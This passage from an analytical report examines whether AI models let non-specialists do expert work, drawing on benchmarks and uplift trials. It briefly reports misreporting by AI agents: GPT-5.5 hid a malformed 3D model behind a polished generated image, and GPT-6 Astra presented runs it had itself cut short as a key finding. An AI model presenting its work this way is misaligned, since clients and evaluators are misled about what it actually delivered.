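The $0.10 also assumes that many people keep the chips busy. If the structural engineer rented all eight alone and ran one agent that wrote 50 tokens a second without a pause, it would write 180,000 tokens in an hour. Moonshot charges $10 per million tokens written, so the same output would cost $1.80 there, plus a charge for what the agent read. Renting the chips for the hour would cost $17.50 however much the agent wrote. A private copy makes sense for a firm with dozens of users or with designs it can't send to anyone else. Everyone else will buy open-weight models by the token, as they buy closed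 ones, but with several sellers to choose from.

### Borders

The models a person can buy also depend on where they live. Anthropic limits even its free plan to supported countries. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI sells its models in China, so an engineer there would turn to Kimi or DeepSeek instead.

Governments also restrict the hardware. The United States has limited exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, arguing that they could help China's armed forces and weapons programmes. People who download a model's weights from another country still need such chips to run the largest models.

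Export controls are open to the same objection as approval schemes, because they favour companies that already have the chips. A large Chinese technology company may have stocked up before the rules tightened, or may be able to design its own chips. A small engineering firm can do neither, so it has to rent chips from the larger company. Supporters of the controls can reply that the rules are meant to slow a rival state, and that its biggest companies are restricted by them too. That may justify the controls, but the small firm is still at a disadvantage.

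## How close does a model working alone come to an expert?

A small firm that can buy or rent a model still has to decide how much of a job to give it. Scores on science questions are a poor guide because clients pay engineers and researchers for finished work, such as a report they can act on or a program that runs. Several organisations have therefore built tests from real jobs. They give a model the brief and files a professional would receive, let it work alone, and compare the result with a professional's.

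### Office tasks with blind grading

OpenAI's GDPval tests models on work from 44 mostly digital occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all, and a typical one takes a person about seven hours. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker prepares a quotation from a price list and makes sure it meets World Health Organization standards. An expert compares the model's work with a human professional's, without knowing which is which, and picks the better one or declares a tie.

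*What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had the best score in February 2026, at 74%. Graders preferred its work on 60% of the tasks and called a tie on 14%. Stronger models have come out since, so the best score today is probably higher.

A score of 74% doesn't mean that a model can do 74% of a job. The score also counts every loss equally, whether the model's report was slightly clumsy or contained an error that would have cost the client a lot of money. Brand and Burnham could not determine whether the graders judged the work as paying customers would or by superficial features.

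### Freelance projects from brief to delivery

According to Brand and Burnham, the Remote Labor Index contains 240 projects that experienced freelancers had completed for paying clients on Upwork. The freelancers reported spending an average of 29 hours on each project and earned about $600 for it. Judges compare the model's files with the freelancer's and count the project as automated only if the model's work is at least as good. The judges must be able to see or hear the result, so the index is weighted towards 3D models, architectural plans, video and other media. It is therefore weak evidence of how well models do research or structural calculations.

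The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives July 2026 scores on an index that the nonprofit built with the data company Scale AI. Claude Fable 5 automated 15.8% of the index's projects, or about 38, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. When the index launched less than a year earlier, the best agent automated 2.5%.

Part of this rise comes from better setups. The first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. The later ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised each draft until it approved one or the money ran out. But Claude Opus 4.5 already had more time and software than the first agents and scored only about 4%, so the models must have improved too.

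The failures have also become harder to spot. At launch, Scale AI found that 35.7% of failed submissions were incomplete or malformed, with obvious faults such as truncated videos or missing files, and that 45.6% were below a professional standard. In a later project, GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture of a redesigned bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and malformed, which a client who looked only at the picture would have missed.

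### Code that a maintainer would accept

Most coding tests count a model's program as a success if it gives the right results when run. A change to a program can pass such a test and still be unwelcome because it ignores the project's conventions or makes the code harder to alter later. In open-source projects, anyone can read the code and propose changes, and maintainers decide which changes to merge, or accept into the project.

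Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, built its FrontierCode test around that decision. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Introducing FrontierCode* that buyers can now take correct code for granted and should ask whether it is good code. In an earlier version of the test, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an agent gets a copy of a project and one reported problem to fix. Hidden tests check the fix, and a maintainer's list of criteria covers whether the fix breaks anything else, how clean it is and whether it follows the project's conventions. Epoch AI did not have enough information to judge whether that version was sound.

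Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 on 27 October 2026. In Anthropic's comparison the following month, Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 49.1% (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The leading model therefore still falls well short of what maintainers want, even on problems that somebody else has found and described.

### Epoch AI's test on its own jobs

Epoch AI began testing agents on its own work in February 2026, when its researcher Anson Ho gave them three tasks that people there had done. The agents failed all three. By October the group had a larger test, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as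 a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

Epoch's staff graded the results against a rubric of what they would expect from a human colleague. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October with an average of 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) count that as failure in *We tried to automate Epoch*, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task if a person had submitted it. The models may have met the easier items on the rubric and missed the harder ones, so 65% does not mean that they are two-thirds of the way to taking over the tasks.

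On one hard item, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small pilot experiment on other AI models. It set their token limits too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. A careful researcher would have noticed the blanks, raised the limit and started again. GPT-6 Astra instead presented the blanks as a key finding about the other models' abilities.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on newer models in November. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, but two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor when they analysed a data centre.

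The models showed weaknesses in judgement on the research tasks. They reused existing ideas when they needed new ones, stuck with their first attempts, and struggled to pick out the findings that mattered. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious problem for anyone relying on a model to catch its own mistakes.

The result is limited because Epoch is one small organisation and its staff were grading attempts at their own jobs. No model passed any task partly because of how Epoch chooses the tasks. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps removing tasks once models can do them, models will always appear to fail the ones that remain.

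Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, rates the same model more highly. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) calls it "almost" AGI (artificial general intelligence), which Mollick defines as a model as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. But this definition leaves out most whole jobs, and Mollick still finds important areas where the model falls well behind people. These gaps no longer come from simple errors or invented facts, so they are harder to describe. Hong's list of weaknesses describes some of them reasonably well.

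### Time horizons and a 50% success rate

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, summarises a model's ability as a length of time. It records how long skilled people take over a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has the model attempt each one. Then it fits a curve of this form:

p(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for a task, p(t) is the model's chance of succeeding at it, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon, h, is the value of t at which that chance is 50%.

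The horizon measures the human's time and not the model's, which may be a few minutes. Someone who needs more than a 50% chance has to choose much shorter tasks. If β is 1, a model with a horizon of eight hours has these chances:

| Time a skilled person needs | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 2 hours | 80% |
| 53 minutes | 90% |
| 5 minutes | 99% |

Delegating a job to a model can save time even if the model has only a 50% chance of success. Suppose a specialist needs H hours for a job, instructing a model and checking its work takes c hours, and the model succeeds with probability p. If the model fails, the specialist does the whole job. Delegating then takes c + (1 − p) × H hours on average, so it saves time only if c is less than p × H. For an eight-hour job and a 50% chance, instructing and checking must take under four hours. For a 29-hour freelance project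 and Claude Fable 5's 15.8%, the limit is about 4.6 hours, and the client would still need the freelancer about five times out of six. The calculation assumes that the buyer has the ability to recognise a failure and a specialist to turn to, and the structural engineer may have neither.

Token costs also matter on long projects. The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project, and if every project had used the full amount, each acceptable one would have cost about $950. Claude Opus 4.8 had a $50 limit, so each acceptable project would have cost up to $600, the same as a freelancer's average fee. The real costs were lower because many projects finished below the limit, but it's not clear that either model was much cheaper than a freelancer.

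Time horizons are also a poor guide outside software. They assume that work which takes people longer is harder for models, but the Center for AI Safety found that success rates on freelance projects stayed flat or rose slightly as the human time increased. Models still can't transcribe a piece of music, which is quick for a skilled person, yet they can finish some programming in minutes that would take a person hours. A horizon of many hours therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can produce a drawing that takes a draughtsman one hour.

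### Why high scores don't guarantee usable work

Tests can lose their value because developers tune models to them or because the information they rely on goes out of date. More than half of GDPval's tasks depend on web research, and Brand and Burnham found that about 5% are set at a time that has now passed. One is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model can now look up what happened.

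Most tests also leave out the irrelevant material that surrounds real work. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index supply only the files that a task needs. AA-Briefcase, a test from Artificial Analysis, spreads the necessary information across thousands of messages, emails, meeting transcripts and data files, as it would be in a company. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the leading model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on just 3% of the 91 tasks. That standard is harsh, and a good human analyst might often miss a criterion too, but its harshness is a weaker explanation for the 31 tasks on which no model met even half of the criteria.

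Real clients also rarely know exactly what they want at the start, but all the tests Brand and Burnham reviewed give the model a single written request and grade the result. A developer building the foundation tool would probably ask whether the machine runs at one speed or several, and would show the engineer an early version. If the request leaves out the speeds, an agent working alone has to guess them.

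AI grading can also inflate scores. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it on results from older models until it accepted about as many projects as human judges did. On newer models, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, where human judges accepted 6.25%, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, where they accepted 8.33%. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it can track progress, but its acceptance rates aren't a reliable measure of how much of the work a buyer could use. Judging this work requires opening a 3D model in the proper software and inspecting it, which is one of the things agents do worst.

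A model's score also depends on how good the work has to be. Fortune (2026) reports a study in which MIT researchers tested for "minimally sufficient" work rather than excellence. They estimated that success rates were rising by up to 11 percentage points a year, and that by 2029 most models would do 80% to 95% of text-based tasks to that standard. They could not say whether models would ever approach excellent or perfect work. Minimally sufficient work is good enough for an email, but few clients would accept it in the calculations for a foundation.

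### Cheap models against expensive ones

Some tests show almost no advantage for the most expensive models. APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, uses tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. The model has to find what it needs among irrelevant files, and an AI judge then checks its answer against a list of facts. In February 2026 the best score was 30%. Mercor has since revised the test, so the new scores aren't directly comparable with that figure, but Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists these as the current leaders:

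| Model | Score | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 75.5% | ±4.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 73.5% | ±4.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% | ±4.9 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 67.8% | ±5.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.8% | ±5.1 |

The cheaper Sonnet and Flash models did about as well as Claude Fable 5.1, which had the highest list price of the five. The margins of error overlap, so Sonnet 5.5 may not be better than Fable 5.1. Mercor also ran most of these models at their highest effort settings, so the savings may be smaller than the list prices suggest.

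The gap is wider on longer or vaguer work. Fable 5 automated nearly twice as many freelance projects as Opus 4.8, though with three times the budget. In Epoch AI's October test, the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, where the best closed models were strongest. After using the models, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, similarly recommends Claude Fable 5.2 for difficult, complex or long tasks, but finds it no better than the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes.

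Price is not a reliable guide at the top of the range either. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the same list price, but Fable scored 17 points higher on Epoch's tasks. Kan and colleagues found the opposite order with GDPx, their set of 206 tasks from 14 specialist suppliers. Astra came first overall, although it did badly at software engineering, the part of the test closest to what the structural engineer needs. A firm choosing between them would learn more by testing both on a few of its own finished jobs, where it already knows what a good result looks like.

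## Can people do technical work they were never trained for?

A model that can't finish a job alone may still enable an untrained person to do it, if that person can supply what the model lacks. Many people already ask ChatGPT for help with work outside their occupation. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI finding that 43.5% of work-related ChatGPT messages about occupation-specific tasks concern an occupation other than the sender's. For example, an accountant might ask for a Python script.

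A message to a model shows only that someone attempted a task. To learn whether untrained people succeed, researchers have to compare those who have a model with those who don't, and compare both groups with professionals.

### Consultants attempting data science

The first large test of this kind took place at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consulting firm, in spring 2024. In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues randomly assigned BCG consultants to two groups. One group could use ChatGPT, then running OpenAI's GPT-4, and had 15 to 20 minutes of training in asking it technical questions. The other had equivalent training in using Google and sites such as Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. More than 60% of the consultants had never coded or knew only the basics.

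Each consultant attempted two of three data science tasks, with 90 minutes for each. In the coding task, they wrote Python to clean and combine two data files and find the five customers with the highest average cost. In the statistics task, they looked for mistakes in a plan for predicting which couples would take out a mortgage, and interpreted charts. In the prediction task, they used past football results to work out how predictable each match was. The researchers designed all three tasks so that ChatGPT would get them wrong if a consultant simply gave it the task.

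Forty-four BCG data scientists did the same tasks without AI, and their average score was the benchmark. The table shows how many percentage points below the benchmark each group of consultants scored. The one-point discrepancy in the last row is due to rounding.

| Task | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 63 below | 14 below | 49 |
| Statistics | 32 below | 12 below | 20 |
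| Prediction | 43 below | 26 below | 18 |

These are very large gains for a short training session and a chat assistant. On coding, the difference between the consultants with ChatGPT and the data scientists was not statistically significant. But the coding score gave credit for each of ten steps, and the final list of customers was right only if all ten were. Most of the wrong lists would have been of little use to a client. Five consultants with ChatGPT got everything right, out of 167 who handed in the task, and nobody without it did.

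The consultants gained most from ChatGPT where the instructions were most detailed. The coding task told them how to treat missing, junk and duplicate entries, because the team wanted to measure coding separately from knowing what the code should do. In the prediction task, they had to choose a method themselves, and they stayed 26 points behind. Even those who already coded comfortably finished 20 points behind on prediction with ChatGPT, compared with 5 points on each of the other two tasks. The marking may exaggerate the gap on prediction a little. Wiles and colleagues scored each prediction by its distance from the nearest data scientist's answer, so a sound but unusual method would have lost marks.

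Only about half of the 986 consultants who signed up and were assigned to a group finished the trial: 573 began, and 487 submitted both tasks. Dropouts can distort a trial if more people leave one group than the other. Here 260 people finished with ChatGPT and 227 without, a difference small enough to be chance. Wiles and colleagues also recalculated the results in a way that allows for uneven dropout, and the main gains remained significant. This adjustment doesn't account for the 413 people who never started. If they were busier or less interested in technical work than the others, the gains may apply only to willing volunteers at a firm that hires very selectively.

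The consultants also used an old model, GPT-4, as a chat assistant and ran the code themselves. A current agent could probably complete the coding task alone in a few minutes, so the 14-point gap on that task is a poor guide to the gap today. The prediction result may be less outdated, since Epoch AI's staff found in November 2026 that the best models struggled with research tasks that required new ideas and good judgement.

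At the end, all the consultants answered five technical questions without ChatGPT, and those who had used it earlier did no better than those who hadn't. The paper therefore compares the model to an exoskeleton, which makes a person stronger only while they wear it. A few hours is a short time to learn statistics, though, so the result doesn't show what happens to people who work this way for years.

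The consultants who had used ChatGPT also became worse at judging what it could do. Wiles and colleagues showed everyone seven problems and asked how likely GPT-4 was to solve each one. GPT-4 could not solve four of them, including finding the best next move in a game of noughts and crosses. For those four, the consultants who had just spent hours using ChatGPT rated its chances 5 to 10 points higher than the other group did. Consultants who were overconfident at the start still gained a great deal from ChatGPT, only slightly less than the rest. Overconfidence is likely to do more harm outside an experiment, where nobody marks the work afterwards and the consultant has to decide whether to call in a data scientist.

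*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) reports a similar average gain from a randomised experiment. The participants, who resembled early-career knowledge workers, had to teach themselves a technical subject with either a language model or traditional resources. Those with the model did better on average, but some benefited much more than others.

### Developers attempting marketing copy

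In *The GenAI Wall Effect*, Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) asked 78 employees of IG Group, a British financial trading company, to outline and then write an article for the company's website. Twelve were web analysts, who write such articles regularly. Twenty-six were marketing specialists, who do related work but don't usually write the articles, and 40 were software developers and data scientists, who hadn't trained for this work. The researchers randomly chose who could use IG's own AI tools, and IG executives scored the results from 1 to 5.

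The marks below come from *Gen AI Won't Make Your Employees Experts* (Harvard Business Review, 2026) and *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (Rand, 2026).

| Group | Outline without AI | Outline with AI | Article with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Developers and data scientists | 3.02 | 4.05 | 3.42 |

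With AI, the marketing specialists, developers and data scientists all outlined articles about as well as the web analysts, and better than web analysts working without it. The marketing specialists also wrote the articles nearly as well as the analysts. The developers and data scientists scored about 13% lower than the analysts on writing, and their articles scored about 3.4 whether they had AI or not. Vendraminelli and colleagues call the point at which AI stops closing the gap the "GenAI wall".

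Interviews with participants in *Hitting the ‘GenAI wall’* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026) suggest that some developers and data scientists went wrong by editing the AI's draft as if it were technical documentation. They cut text that sounded like marketing, removed lines inviting readers to act, and made articles too short to do well in search results. One data scientist who had not understood the hooks the AI suggested admitted, "I added random stuff to make it more 'marketing.'" Others pasted in what the AI gave them. The marketing specialists had not written such articles either, but they knew what a good one looked like and could improve the draft.

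The researchers explain the results by "knowledge distance", or how much of the knowledge a task needs is missing from a person's own occupation. Rand's analogy is a musician who plays one woodwind instrument and can pick up another fairly easily, but would struggle with a violin. A model can supply missing facts and do the writing, but it can't easily supply the ability to recognise a bad draft, because a person who lacks that ability doesn't know to ask for it. An outline requires less of this judgement because it follows a template and most people can tell whether a list of headings makes sense.

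Skill with AI didn't make up for working far from one's own field. Candelon and Bojinov note that the developers and data scientists were highly capable users of AI tools but still did worse than the marketing staff.

The experiment is too small to be conclusive. Its benchmark is the web analysts' work, and if half of them were given AI, the benchmark for articles written with AI comes from six people. The experiment also didn't isolate the effect of distance from the task, because the two groups of outsiders differed in many other ways. Developers may write plainer prose or care less about marketing for reasons that have little to do with knowledge. A trial with ten or more occupations at different distances from the same task would give much better evidence of whether the wall exists and where it is. Candelon and Bojinov expect the wall to move as models improve.

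The claim about cheap AI usually concerns people moving into engineering, but these engineers were moving out of it, into marketing. Marketing copy gives its writer almost no feedback before publication, whereas a program either runs or fails to run, and a structural engineer can check its output against a hand calculation. An outsider in engineering can therefore catch some mistakes that an outsider in marketing would miss, but not hidden errors like those in the finite element programs that Hamdi and colleagues studied.

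Distance also helps explain why the BCG consultants did so well with code when the IG developers did so badly with prose. The consultants already cleaned data at work in Excel and similar tools, so they knew what a clean table should look like and mainly lacked Python skills. In IG's terms, they resembled the marketing specialists. So does the engineer who wants a foundation tool, who knows the problem well but has little coding knowledge. A software developer who asked an agent to design the foundation itself would be in the position of IG's developers, and a bad foundation could do much more harm than a bad article.

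AI did save everyone time. According to Rand, an outline took 23 minutes with AI and about 63 without, and an article took 22 minutes instead of 87. If the developers saved as much time as the average participant, AI let them write equally mediocre articles in about a quarter of the time. That would be useful to a company that needs a passable article and has no writer available.

### Records from a coding agent

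Neither trial let people use a modern agent. Anthropic's much larger study of one such agent, Claude Code, covers sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, but it did not assign them to groups. Everything it reports about them depends on how a model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, interpreted the transcripts.

The model rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale, from novice to expert. It based the rating on how precisely the user gave directions, what the user asked the agent to verify, and whether the user tended to correct the agent or the other way around. It inferred the user's occupation separately, from clues such as file names, vocabulary and documents, and could do so in about 70% of sessions. It was instructed not to treat coding as a sign of a coding job, so a lawyer who builds a script to check contracts counts as a lawyer.

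A session counted as a verified success only if the model judged that the user had got what they wanted and there was hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved changes that matched the request, or a message from the user confirming that the work was right. By this measure, novices succeeded in 15% of sessions and users rated intermediate or higher in 28 to 33%. In sessions that produced code, software workers succeeded 34% of the time and people in other occupations 29%.

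Looser measures of success produce the same ordering. Novices at least partly succeeded in 77% of sessions, against 91 to 92% for users rated intermediate or higher, so novices failed outright more than twice as often. When a session ran into trouble, such as an error or repeated attempts at the same thing, novices still reached verified success in 4% of cases and experts in 15%. Novices gave up without writing any code in 19% of troubled sessions, compared with 5 to 7% for everyone else. Anthropic compared sessions of the same kind, estimated value, subject and month to reduce the chance that experts had chosen easier jobs.

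The gap between software workers and everyone else almost disappears under the looser measure (89% against 88%). Managers had the highest rate of verified success of any large group, slightly above software workers. They may be good at delegating, or more likely to type messages like "yes, that's what I wanted", which count as evidence of success.

That last possibility points to the study's most serious weakness. It rates both expertise and success from the same transcript, partly on the same evidence. If a user asks the agent to run tests, the request makes the user look more expert, and the tests, if they pass, provide the hard evidence that verified success requires. Another user with an equally good program who never mentions tests looks like a novice and leaves no proof of success. Some of the gap between 15% and 28% could arise this way even if both programs worked.

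The result of a session could also affect the expertise rating. When a session goes badly, the agent may spend more time correcting the user, and the user's instructions may become vaguer and more frustrated. The model would then rate the user as a novice partly because the session failed. Shared evidence explains the gap in partial success less easily, because partial success doesn't require passing tests, but the same model still judged both expertise and success from the same text.

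Anthropic checked some of these labels against automatic logs of whether a session changed any code. The logs showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions that the model had labelled as creating or modifying code. This is good evidence for the labels for types of work, but it doesn't validate the ratings of expertise, which no log records. A cleaner study would ask users about their training before they began and give the finished programs to judges who had never seen the conversation.

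Users also selected themselves. A lawyer who installs a coding agent is probably keener on technology than most lawyers and probably has a problem that seems suitable. Enthusiasts may also contribute dozens of sessions to the data, while people who tried the tool once and gave up contribute only one. The 29% is therefore what interested outsiders achieve, and a lawyer picked at random would probably do worse.

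Some people outside software occupations already know how to program. One of the largest non-software groups in the data includes scientists, many of whom have written code for years. Anthropic's occupation figures combine them with people who have never programmed, such as some structural engineers, so the five-point gap is probably smaller than the gap between professional programmers and people who can't program.

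Anthropic sells a coding agent, so it benefits from the finding that people in every occupation can use it, and much less from the finding that novices usually fail to reach a verified success. Nobody outside Anthropic can reread the private transcripts. But the company published the full text of its rating instructions and drew its examples from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions, so other researchers could try the same method on those sessions.

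Success rates rose over the seven months for both software workers and people in other occupations, and the small gap between them held steady. Better models therefore helped both groups about equally.

### What outsiders build, and whom clients still hire

*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes the kind of success we would expect from Anthropic's figures. Its author, a non-programmer, built an app in Romanian for managing school trips, a problem she and her colleagues faced at work. "Vibe coding" means making software by describing it to a model instead of writing the code. She wrote a specification, had Google's model build the app, tested it, and corrected its faults, some of them significant. She is judging her own app, and people whose apps never worked are less likely to write papers about them. But the case shows how domain expertise helps, since she knew what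 organising a school trip involves and could see when the app got it wrong.

People without her persistence may not know how good their software is. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) surveyed 162 people who build software this way, including non-coders, novices and professional developers. The three groups gave broadly similar accounts of the quality of the code. Non-coders may be getting code as good as the professionals get, but it is at least as likely that many of them can't see the difference. The paper concludes that the practice has given more people access to software creation, but has not spread the expertise to evaluate it.

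Hiring data can test this without relying on people's opinions of their own work. If untrained people could do a specialist's job with a model, clients would have less reason to pay the specialist. Chin and colleagues compared more than 36,000 ChatGPT conversations with job posts on Upwork. Content writing made up 14.5% of the conversations but 1.3% of the posts, and from the first half of 2023 to the first half of 2025, the number of writing posts fell more than twice as fast as posts overall. Many people who used to hire a writer are probably now drafting the text themselves.

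In technical work, by contrast, mobile app development accounted for 0.2% of the conversations but 7.8% of the posts in early 2026, and its share of posts had risen by 2.3 percentage points in a year. Civil and structural engineering made up only 0.5% of posts, but its share also rose slightly. Chin and colleagues think clients still want freelancers to do technical implementation and deliver finished products.

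Of the 63 categories that Chin and colleagues could match, 20 did not fit the simple rule that work loses share on Upwork when people do a lot of it in ChatGPT. Web development lost 2 percentage points of Upwork's posts over the same year, the largest fall of any category, and small scripts also lost share, although neither is common in ChatGPT conversations. One possible explanation is that clients now build simple websites and scripts with coding agents, which a sample of ChatGPT conversations may miss.

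These figures are shares of the total, so a category can gain share while its number of posts falls. OpenAI and Upwork produced the report together, and Upwork has an interest in clients continuing to hire freelancers. With those reservations, the posts are evidence against the strongest version of the claim. Clients can buy the same models as freelancers, at the same price, and many still pay someone else to do technical work. Fixed budgets were about 52% higher on posts that involved AI than on comparable posts that didn't. Some of those posts ask the freelancer to improve AI output.

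### Written tests and laboratory work

All of this work is done on a computer, where a model can produce the finished product itself. Much engineering and research also requires someone to handle equipment and materials. Two biology studies from 2026 used models of about the same generation, from mid-2025, but got very different results.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments work on eight sets of hard problems at a computer. These novices were 4.16 times as accurate with language models as with the internet alone. Experts had done four of the sets without models, and the novices with models outscored them on three.

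The comparison with the experts is weaker than it sounds, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while some novices had many hours for their tasks. Only ten novices, from fields such as English and philosophy, did the written and multiple-choice tests, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47, with scientific or technical backgrounds, did the longer problems that required programming. Some participants also had experience testing language models, which most beginners lack. Still, the fourfold gain, with an interval of 2.6 to 6.9, is too large for these weaknesses to explain entirely.

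More surprisingly, the models often scored higher alone than they did with a novice using them. The novices must sometimes have asked poor questions or rejected good answers. Similarly, the IG developers made good marketing copy worse by editing it. AI still helped the biology novices do far better than they could have alone, but it did not raise the scores of the developers' articles. It is hard to say these people did expert work, because the model did most of it and they could not tell which parts to keep.

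In a laboratory, people have to do the work themselves, even with a model's help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading models. The participants worked independently for eight weeks in summer 2025. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core set of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

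So few people finished that the trial could not have detected a modest benefit. The confidence interval runs from models making completion a quarter as likely to making it more than twice as likely. Other measures suggest a small gain. People with models had higher success rates on four of the five individual tasks, though no difference was statistically significant in the full group. When the team broke the tasks into 22 steps, a larger share of the people with models got through 21 of them. Pooling all the results, the team estimated that a model makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.7 to 2.6.

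The models were therefore better at helping people start than at helping them finish. This matters more when tasks depend on each other. If a novice has a 50% chance at each of three such tasks, the chance of completing all three is only 12.5%. A written question ends with one right answer. This difference in length may explain as much of the contrast between the two studies as the difference between screens and laboratories.

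Participants with and without models both named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Between the second week and the eighth, people with models came to think the models had helped them less, while people without models came to think a model would have helped them more. BCG's consultants, by contrast, had grown more confident in ChatGPT after a few hours with it. People may learn more about a model's usefulness from eight weeks of work that visibly fails than from a few hours of use.

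One explanation for the disappointing result is tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) tested this explanation in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by reviewing the participants' conversations and notes. They found that the models had often given incorrect advice, so some novices failed because they followed bad instructions rather than because they lacked manual skill. They also found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

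This is evidence against a permanent barrier between written and practical work, but it isn't conclusive. Better advice helps only a novice who asks for it, understands it and carries it out, and nobody has repeated the trial with new participants and 2026 models. A co-organiser of the trial (METR, 2026) suspects that many participants were slow to learn how to use the models well. For example, about 40% of those with models never uploaded a photograph of their work, though it isn't clear that this would have helped.

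The original result surprised most of the specialists and professional forecasters who had tried to predict it, because models were already outscoring experts on written biology tests. The organiser recommends running such trials about twice a year. Four new frontier models came out during this eight-week trial.

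## Do beginners or experienced specialists gain more?

Within an occupation, AI could help beginners catch up or let experienced specialists pull further ahead. Early trials mostly found that beginners gained more, but several later studies found the opposite. Anthropic's Claude Code records, in which experts succeeded far more often than novices, also suggest that specialists gain more. Firms can give harder work to lower-paid staff if beginners gain more, but if specialists do, cheap models have roughly the opposite effect to democratisation, because they make the scarcest people even more valuable.

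### The early trials

The early studies mostly tested chat assistants and code completion, which suggests the next few lines as a programmer types. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) summarise the best-known ones in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*

| Work | People | Average gain | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 5,172 agents | 15% more issues resolved per hour | Novice and weaker agents, by 30–34%; the most experienced gained little |
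| Professional writing | 444 graduates | Quality up 0.45 standard deviations, time down 0.83 | Weaker writers |
| Software development | 4,867 developers | 26% more tasks completed | Less experienced developers |

A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.45 standard deviations would lift an average writer above about two-thirds of the people working without AI.

The developers worked at Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 company. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) adds that senior developers who already knew their codebase sped up little or not at all. In an earlier experiment, developers using GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool, finished a JavaScript task 55.8% faster than a control group, and less experienced developers again gained more.

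The simplest explanation is that an assistant offers standard answers that experienced specialists already know and beginners don't. In these trials, people steered the tools at every step and the models were far weaker than today's, so the results provide little evidence about agents that do most of the work themselves.

Even for software, the finding that beginners gain more rests on fewer studies than people often assume. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of AI coding assistants, found that only six of the papers in its sample discussed developers' level of experience. Junior developers appeared to benefit more. Some papers reported smaller gains for senior developers, others found no significant effect on them, and one suggested that their productivity fell. Another suggested that only experienced developers benefited.

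### When the model is wrong

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2026) reports a 2023 trial with BCG consultants, which took place before the data science trial. The 758 consultants had either no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 with a short introduction to writing prompts. About half worked on 18 tasks that GPT-4 could do well, such as inventing a product and writing persuasively about it. Among them, those with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better answers.

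Cruces and colleagues report that weaker consultants improved more here too, by about 43%, compared with 17% for the stronger half. Part of that difference may be luck, because the researchers sorted consultants by their results on an earlier task, and someone who happened to do badly on it would probably have improved on the next one anyway.

The other 373 consultants had a business problem that the researchers had chosen because it was beyond GPT-4. They had to combine figures with interviews to reach a recommendation. The results were very different:

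| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
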